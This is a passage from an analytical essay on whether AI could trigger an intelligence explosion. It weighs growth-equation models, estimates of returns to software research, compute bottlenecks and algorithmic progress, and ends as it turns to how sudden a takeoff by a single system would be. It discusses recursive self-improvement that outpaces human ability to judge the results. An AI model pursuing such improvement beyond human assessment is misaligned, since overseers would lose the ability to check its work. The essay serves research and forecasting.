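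Neither settles the question. Yudkowsky gave no evidence that bureaucracy explains the pattern, and Thorstad's fishing pond analogy explains it equally well but would apply to machines too. The world economy has grown partly through more workers and equipment, so its record doesn't show what better thinking could achieve by itself. Chollet compares half-centuries of physics without an agreed unit for measuring discoveries.

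Even if Chollet is right that progress is linear, machines could still eventually go far beyond people. If a chain starts at the human score of 100 and each machine adds ten points, it reaches 1,100 after a hundred machines, eleven times the human score. Linear progress in time would rule out acceleration, but it could still be very fast.

Chollet has since made a different claim, which implies that better designers would eventually stop producing much better designs. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. This would restrain the explosion soon only if human intelligence were already close to the limit. Even then, machines could gain from greater speed, more memory and larger numbers.

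### How many steps are enough

The word "always" makes Chalmers's thesis stronger than his argument requires, because the argument doesn't depend on unlimited growth. He says the thesis can apply to only one class of systems and a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, as long as the increases add up to superintelligence. If each generation improves on the last by ten per cent, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

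Thorstad's evidence is strongest against the longest chains of successive improvements. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge", but he rejects sustained acceleration across many orders of magnitude. He compares it to the growth of world population, which one model in 1960 projected to become infinite by 2026. Population is now on course to level off at around 11 billion, nearly seven times the 1.6 billion of 1900. He calls the overall effect relatively modest, but a similar increase in the best machines' ability to do research would be a large change for the people they replaced. Ord makes the general point that a model can fail near a plateau and still be right about a very large rise before it.

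The best recent defence, *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, uses this gap by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, calls the extremes highly improbable but treats a short, safety-relevant burst of self-improvement as credible.

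*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate endless changes to itself without any standard for telling which are improvements. This objection applies to short chains as well as long ones. In a broad intelligence explosion, the part that judges the results may also need to improve, and a system that judges itself may mistake agreement with its own judgments for correctness.

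People can judge the first few generations of designs, as they do for AI systems now. They can keep doing so for longer where results are easy to check, such as the speed of a program or the validity of a formal proof. The difficulty grows once machines make research decisions that no person can assess. This happens somewhere above the human level, where the argument most needs improvement to continue.

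The argument therefore needs only a bounded version of the premise. Machines must keep designing machines that are better designers, with some reliable way of recognising the improvements, for enough generations to far surpass the best human designers. Thorstad has not shown that this is unlikely, though Chalmers's Turing example is only weak evidence for it. Even if the premise is true, those generations might take two years or two hundred years.

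## The growth equation and its threshold

Machines could take two years or two hundred to far surpass the best human designers, depending on how much each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses some of its thinking to get more chips, faster chips or better algorithms, and the return is the additional thinking that these make possible.

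### Yudkowsky's returns and Bostrom's ratio

Yudkowsky used Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor to illustrate the idea, though he denied that intelligence must behave like uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's reactor in December 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms. If the immediately released neutrons had been enough to produce an average of 1.0006 without the late ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

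AI research has slow returns from newly designed chips and fast returns from better software. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the fast returns are enough for an AI to become far more capable before it needs any new factories, because it can rewrite its own software or get more existing chips.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with two milder scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing, so work *w* returns only log *w*. A thousand units of work then return about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those raises the next return to only 6.91. In an "intelligence combustion", machines gradually take over a larger share of the world's thinking, and the economy moves smoothly to a faster rate of exponential growth. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

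His evidence for the explosion came largely from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also inferred engineering difficulty from evolutionary time, as Good did in his comparison with a lizard.

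Yudkowsky did not measure the returns. He had no unit for measuring thought, and he said that nobody understood well enough how hard it is to improve a general AI. He proposed that people on each side write down the return curve they believe in and say which historical observations would refute it.

Nick Bostrom, who had debated Vinge in 1998, offered a compact formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

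rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to jump once the system supplied most of the effort.

The formula is true almost by definition. If progress slows, someone can always blame weaker effort or greater recalcitrance, and without a unit for either, no observation would show which explanation is right. To predict anything, the formula needs a rule for how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

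### The standard model

Economists already had such a rule. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and people who model AI progress now apply it to software:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of *A*, the software level. For the equation to describe the feedback loop, *A* has to measure how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips, so that doubling *A* is like doubling the number of AI researchers. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace of growth.

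The exponent λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

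*R*^λ takes the place of Bostrom's optimisation power, and *A*^β/*k* the place of his recalcitrance. Unlike his ratio, the equation can be wrong.

In the first case, people do the research and their numbers grow at a steady rate. Software growth then settles at the rate where the extra effort offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Dividing the growth rate of *A* by that of *R* gives λ/β, which is *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. The ratio of historical growth rates therefore gives a rough estimate of *r*.

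Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, and with *R* = *cA* the equation becomes

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

When the software level doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

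Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff makes the same assumption in his equation for the price of computing.

The threshold here differs from the one in Fermi's reactor. In the reactor, a steady average above one neutron produces doublings at regular intervals. The growth equation produces regular doublings when *r* is exactly 1, and the intervals get shorter when *r* is above 1.

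### Two cases

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then *r* is 1.25, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. The infinite series of doublings takes a total of 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46, months.

With β = 1.25, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. The table gives the total time in months, with the steady case in between.

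| Doublings | Improvement in software | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 times | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 | 32 times | 23 | 30 | 44 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 35 | 60 | 148 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 43 | 120 | 983 |

After two doublings, the three cases are only two months apart, and it would probably be impossible to tell them apart from real data at that stage. After twenty doublings, the fastest case has taken less than four years and the slowest more than eighty.

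The 46-month limit, like Solomonoff's infinity point, is a property of the equation, which includes no minimum time for an experiment and no maximum efficiency for a program. After forty doublings, software would have to be about a trillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling, including any training and testing, would have to take 17 hours.

The height of the ceiling on software improvement has little effect on timing if *r* is high enough. Raising the ceiling from a thousandfold improvement to a millionfold one adds less than nine months to the time needed to reach it when *r* is 1.25, compared with about seventy years when *r* is 0.8.

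### Fast progress below the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not guarantee fast progress. With λ = 1 and β = 0.99, *r* is slightly more than 1.01, so the loop accelerates and the equation's solution becomes infinite at a finite time. But if the first doubling takes six months, that time is about 72 years away.

Progress can also be very fast below the threshold. Suppose that human researchers double the software level every six months, and that handing the work to AI makes progress eight times as fast at first. With *r* at 0.8, the pace then falls with every doubling, but the first five doublings still take only about five and a half months, instead of two and a half years at the old pace. The slowdown would do little to reassure a laboratory's competitors or its government.

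The stock of chips is also growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, puts growth in the computing power available to run AI at very roughly 2.5 times a year. If *c* in the equation grows at that rate, an *r* below 1 no longer means that progress dies away. It settles at a steady rate instead, and software improves each year by a factor of

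2.5^(*r*/(1 − *r*))

With *r* at 0.5, the steady growth rate is a factor of 2.5 a year. With *r* at 0.8, it is a factor of about 39, which is so fast that we should probably be suspicious of the equation. Growth stays at the steady rate only while companies can keep adding chips fast enough. Still, the threshold at *r* = 1 determines only whether software can accelerate without more chips, and a very rapid transition doesn't require that.

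### What history suggests about *r*

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27, and the paper's more careful method gives 0.32. If λ is 1, an *r* of 0.32 makes β about 3.1. An AI research loop with returns that poor would slow sharply. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take 26 months and the third more than nine years.

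Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same data with a version of the equation that allows for random variation. To measure the uncertainty of the result, they refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of these, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding those six gave a median *r* of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. Including them raised the standard error to 17.4, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

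They concluded that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research had any effect on productivity. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the data to estimate how much.

Research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily, so their correlation is 0.974. This makes 66 yearly observations worth about as much as three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio *r* = λ/β is much easier to estimate, but it isn't enough to predict speed. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is still 1.25, but the series that added up to 46 months now adds up to about 90.

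It is also hard to decide whose research to count. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they could not construct a single series for the research behind it, which spanned generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. If a count leaves out some contributors, the effect on *r* depends on how fast the missing group was growing. A new field often grows quickly from almost nothing, so counting only its own members makes research effort appear to rise faster than it did, and the estimate of *r* comes out too low.

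An economy is in any case a poor model for AI software. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil and two colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, applies the same methods to several kinds of program. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They test each proposed change by having versions play one another, and they record how much it raises the program's rating. Erdil and his colleagues converted these ratings into the reduction in computing needed to play equally well, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They used the number of tests to measure research effort.

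Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could easily be above it. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against an explosion. The evidence may be even weaker, because a test is mostly computers playing chess, so the estimate reflects the returns to running more experiments at least as much as the returns to thinking harder. An explosion driven by AI researchers on fixed chips would need returns to thinking harder.

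The median estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources) and programs that solve logical puzzles were all above 1, but none was significantly above it. For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of software progress and a count of people publishing papers, so each estimate rests on a single data point and their prior assumptions. The vision figures measure how much computing it takes to train a program, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a program needs. Neither is quite the same as *A* in the loop, which is how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips.

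Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other four fields, but finds it "very plausible" that *r* for software exceeds 1. It does not consider this strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. That assessment seems about right, though the chess result would deserve more weight if improving a chess program were more like training a language model.

### Estimates for language models

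Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, *r* was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. But a count of language papers omits relevant research in other fields. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea drew heavily on computer vision research.

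Their other estimate used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. They estimated that software improved about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of software progress by the logarithm of research input gives an *r* of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

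This number depends heavily on the figure for software progress, which is much less certain than the figures for staff and spending. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It adds that existing estimates rely on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. If software had improved tenfold a year at OpenAI, the same calculation would give an *r* of about 2.

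The estimate may also be too low because OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the growth in research effort and raise *r*. But Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI researchers multiply while the computing for their experiments stays fixed, the relevant *r* falls to about a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

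Historical data therefore don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on, but they make two extreme views hard to defend. If *r* for software were as low as Bloom's figure for the economy, the estimates for individual programs should be much lower than they are. And anyone who is certain that *r* is well above 1 has to explain why the field with the best data doesn't support that.

### The Forethought and AI Futures models

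Two Forethought papers from 2025 go further. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, asked whether the loop would accelerate once AI had automated AI research. They relied largely on Epoch AI's estimates and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to estimate the size of such an explosion by simulating it many times. Each simulation drew different values for *r*, for the initial speed-up from automation and for how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top, so the range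 includes both rapid slowdown and rapid acceleration.

They judged it about 60% likely that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, measured at the recent rate of progress from software and chips combined. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. These percentages are best read as their careful opinions. The simulation shows what follows from the ranges they assumed, but it isn't evidence for those ranges.

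The limits of software are the least certain of the three inputs. The estimates come from interviews about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the brain, and other people then reviewed the answers. In a later reply to comments on the paper, one author accepted that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulation had assumed, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range should also put more probability on software running out of improvements early, unless there is a reason to widen it only at the top.

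Both papers model what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, in which better AI counts only as more AI. As Ho and Whitfill point out, an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write coherently, would change very little. Better researchers may be worth much more than additional ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields the best people are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, although human brains vary only modestly in size. If AI becomes more intelligent as well as more numerous, *r* could be higher than the historical estimates. But AI's intelligence has probably grown more slowly than its efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence instead would lower *r*.

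The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to model quality directly in the December 2025 version of its takeoff model. The model separates coding from *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated coding, each additional programmer adds less, because a laboratory's chips also limit how many experiments it can run. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the speed of the later stages depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, progress can accelerate through better taste alone.

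This describes research better than a headcount does, but taste is harder to measure. The modellers start from how much human researchers differ in taste and extrapolate beyond the best of them. Nobody has seen a researcher with taste far above the human range, so there is no data for the most important part of the forecast. The model also still has a threshold, so a small error in the estimate of how quickly taste improves can change the forecast from a takeoff of months to one of many years.

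### Stretching the equation

Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. An estimate of *r* based on slow growth might still hold then, but no historical data can confirm it.

The equation is least believable when research effort jumps suddenly. The exponent λ makes each additional researcher less useful, but as long as it is above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

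The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a change that would fix this. In his version, the current level of software limits how much research effort can be useful at any moment, so adding many researchers at once soon stops helping until the software improves. Ho and Whitfill accept that this solves the problem but note that it makes the equation even harder to estimate. The simpler equation already has more exponents than can be estimated separately from data on the American economy.

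They prefer experiments to more analysis of old data, though they don't expect experiments to settle the matter. Among other things, they suggest finding out how much past software progress came from better training data, which could change the forecast considerably. Measures of software progress usually include better data as well as better algorithms, but AI researchers working on fixed chips might find it much easier to invent an algorithm than to obtain data that only people or the physical world can provide. If most past gains came from such data, an *r* measured from those gains would be too high for a loop that has to run without them.

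## Limits set by computing power and experiments

A researcher who thinks of a new way to train a language model still has to train one to find out whether it works better. On the same chips, the training takes the same time whether the idea took a person a month or a machine a minute. Other delays are longer. A factory has to make any new chip, and a chemical reaction in a laboratory test runs at its usual speed however quickly the machine that ordered the test thinks. Max More made this objection to Vinge in 1998 but didn't quantify it.

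### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and programming, and the other 10 waiting for training runs. If AI did the 90 days of work 100 times faster, that work would take 0.9 days and the whole project 10.9 days, making it about 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 days of waiting, so the project could not become more than 10 times faster.

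Waiting now takes up 92% of the project's time. Cutting it to five days would make the whole project 17 times faster than it was originally, whereas any further increase in thinking speed would save less than a day. AI researchers would therefore have good reason to work on reducing the waiting.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that can improve only one of two processes that a training run needs. If both processes cost the same and the AI makes one almost free, training costs about half as much, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. They call the result a "growth spurt".

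The Amdahl's law calculation assumes that each project needs ten days of experiments no matter how much thought goes into it. That is too pessimistic if a researcher with unlimited time to think can design one experiment to replace five.

### How far thinking can replace compute

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5 and four times as much when σ is 2.

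The standard production function keeps σ constant:

*R* = [*a* · *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) · *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*R* is research effort, as in the growth equation. *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *a* is the weight on compute. With σ at 0.5, the function simplifies to

*R* = 1/(*a*/*K* + (1 − *a*)/*L*)

If labour and compute both equal 1 and have equal weights, *R* is also 1. With compute fixed, multiplying labour by 10 raises *R* to 1.82, multiplying it by 100 raises *R* to 1.98, and *R* approaches 2 as labour grows without limit. The formula is another form of Amdahl's law. If compute has a weight of 0.1 instead, multiplying labour by 100 gives a speed-up of 9.2, the same as in the research project.

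An elasticity above 1 removes the ceiling. With σ at 2 and equal weights, a hundred times as much labour produces about 30 times as much research effort, and ten thousand times as much produces about 2,550 times. When σ is 1, *R* is *K*^*a* · *L*^(1−*a*), which also has no ceiling, but with equal weights a hundred times as much labour produces only ten times as much effort.

Below 1, the exact value matters a great deal. The table gives the ceiling for fixed compute and equal weights.

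| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute, which equals compute's share of the research budget if a laboratory spends its money efficiently. With the two-thirds weight from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

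In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this changes the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the threshold stays at *r* = 1. If σ equals 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share has to exceed 1, so with two-thirds of the weight on compute, *r* has to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and software can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A ceiling of a thousand times today's effort would still leave room for a very large burst of progress before effort reached it.

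### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from company accounts where they could and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute as the cost of renting the chips each firm was probably using.

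Their first specification compares compute per employee with relative prices:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and firms bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. That share would have fallen if it were hard to replace labour with compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a firm to use six times as much of it per employee.

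The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so it replaces compute with the number of such experiments a firm could run. This adds a term to the equation:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) · ln(training compute) + constant

Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to the cost of a researcher. Firms nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them. This time the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve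 nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

The same spending therefore leads to opposite conclusions under the two specifications, because the price of an experiment fell under one and rose under the other. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first specification has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer.

The figure for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio of research compute to training compute of 1 to 3 from a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and applied it to every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, σ would not be affected, because the constant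 in the equation would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time could affect it badly. The second specification is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so its almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

Whitfill and Wu report that their results were similar in every check they tried. But in one check, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which matters because it moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. The standard error was 0.10, so the true value could still be above 1. Even at 0.89, the ceiling with equal weights would be more than 300 times the present research effort.

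### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues still called the 2025 findings inconclusive and cited no newer estimate. They proposed that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggested using AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

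METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a related experiment in 2026 (described by Cunningham and colleagues). AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a shortage of compute, because the agents' budget paid for both thinking and experiments. Tests on such a small model are cheap, so the agents probably ran out of good ideas before compute limited them.

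*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies an elasticity of 0.61, taken from an earlier economic model, to research tasks. Although the elasticity is below 1, the paper finds an explosion in 49% of its simulations, because AI takes over a growing share of the tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. If AI did 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people could work on each remaining one. With an elasticity of 0.5, this would raise the limit on the speedup from 10 times, as given by Amdahl's law, to 100 times. However, adding people to a training run does not make it finish sooner, and the paper leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Its simulations therefore don't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop an explosion.

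### Ways around the bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most thorough reply to the objection. It responds partly to a post in which Epoch AI argued that an explosion would soon run out of compute, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research labour and compute are weighted equally, that elasticity implies that even trillions of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible. It doubts that factory data apply, because AI researchers often learn from small models, whereas a washing machine factory cannot learn much by making a thousandth of a washing machine.

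Smaller experiments are the most direct way around the bottleneck. If a laboratory can predict a method's full-size performance from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. But researchers already do this, so smaller experiments raise the limit only if AI can extrapolate from smaller tests than people can.

Automated researchers could also choose better experiments, check the code before using any chips, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress at a laboratory would be six times as fast if every researcher there were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. This is a small survey of opinions, but it suggests that better judgement gets much more out of the same chips.

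Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu's second specification allows no such gain, because the frontier model also becomes more capable and each near-frontier experiment still uses the same share of the chips. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. Forethought says algorithmic progress has not slowed, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

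Forethought also argues that bottlenecks ease in the long run, as firms learn to organise production around whatever they have most of. It suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since they would also need to test the new way of doing research.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and it concludes that compute would probably not limit an explosion until its later stages. With a thousand times as much labour and equal weights, research effort rises about 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Forethought puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. The essay describes itself as a rough research note, and its ceiling rests largely on the author's judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

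### Algorithms that need scale

Forethought's argument, based on the past ten years, assumes that algorithms would have improved just as much if training runs had stayed small. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes the question of whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key point of dispute about a software intelligence explosion.

The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They estimated from other research that the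 ones they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then trained models of different sizes. An LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, the design behind current systems, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but most later refinements to it gave about the same gain at every size they tested.

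Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figures for large models rest on a very long extrapolation.

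If they are right, some of what looks like steady invention of new algorithms came from running two older ideas on more and more chips. This weakens Forethought's argument, because measured algorithmic progress could have continued even while limits on experiments held back new discoveries. An *r* estimated while compute was growing may also be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion about scale, though its higher estimates of software progress support Forethought's argument.

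Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips increase *T*.

They also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with few chips already do. Nobody has tested whether enough such algorithms exist.

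Gundlach and colleagues' experiments partly support the hope that smaller tests can be enough, since models with at most 29 million parameters were sufficient to show that the transformer's advantage grows. But the researchers already knew which design to examine.

### Software, chip design and chip production

More chips would ease all these limits, and AI could help supply them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production.

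The software loop has the shortest delay. Once AI has found a better algorithm, the laboratory has to train a model with it, which typically takes weeks or months for a large system. Some improvements, such as a faster way of running an existing model, need no new training run and take effect almost immediately.

In the chip design loop, AI designs a better chip for existing factories to make. Engineers have to check the design, a factory has to produce the chips, and someone has to install enough of them to matter, so a round usually takes more than a year. AI could shorten the design work considerably, but much of the manufacturing time would remain.

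The loop through chip production is the slowest, because AI has to help build more factories and the machines that go into them. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip. Drexler's assemblers would have removed most of this delay.

If σ is below 1, an explosion that began in software would come to depend on the slower loops. In the standard production function, doubling the stock of chips doubles the ceiling on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, research could still speed up very quickly after software had reached the ceiling. Chips would contribute to an acceleration only if their growth rate rose, which would require improving chips or adding factories faster than before.

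The data centres that house the chips also take time to build, and some are never built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

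## One system or many, and how sudden the change

A shortage of chips would slow every AI developer, but one developer might still leave the rest behind, and everyone else might still have little warning. Writers on AI use the word *takeoff* for the change from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence. They often use "fast takeoff" to mean that the change is quick, that it comes without warning and that a single project brings it about, but any one of these can be true without the others.

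### Speed, warning and spread

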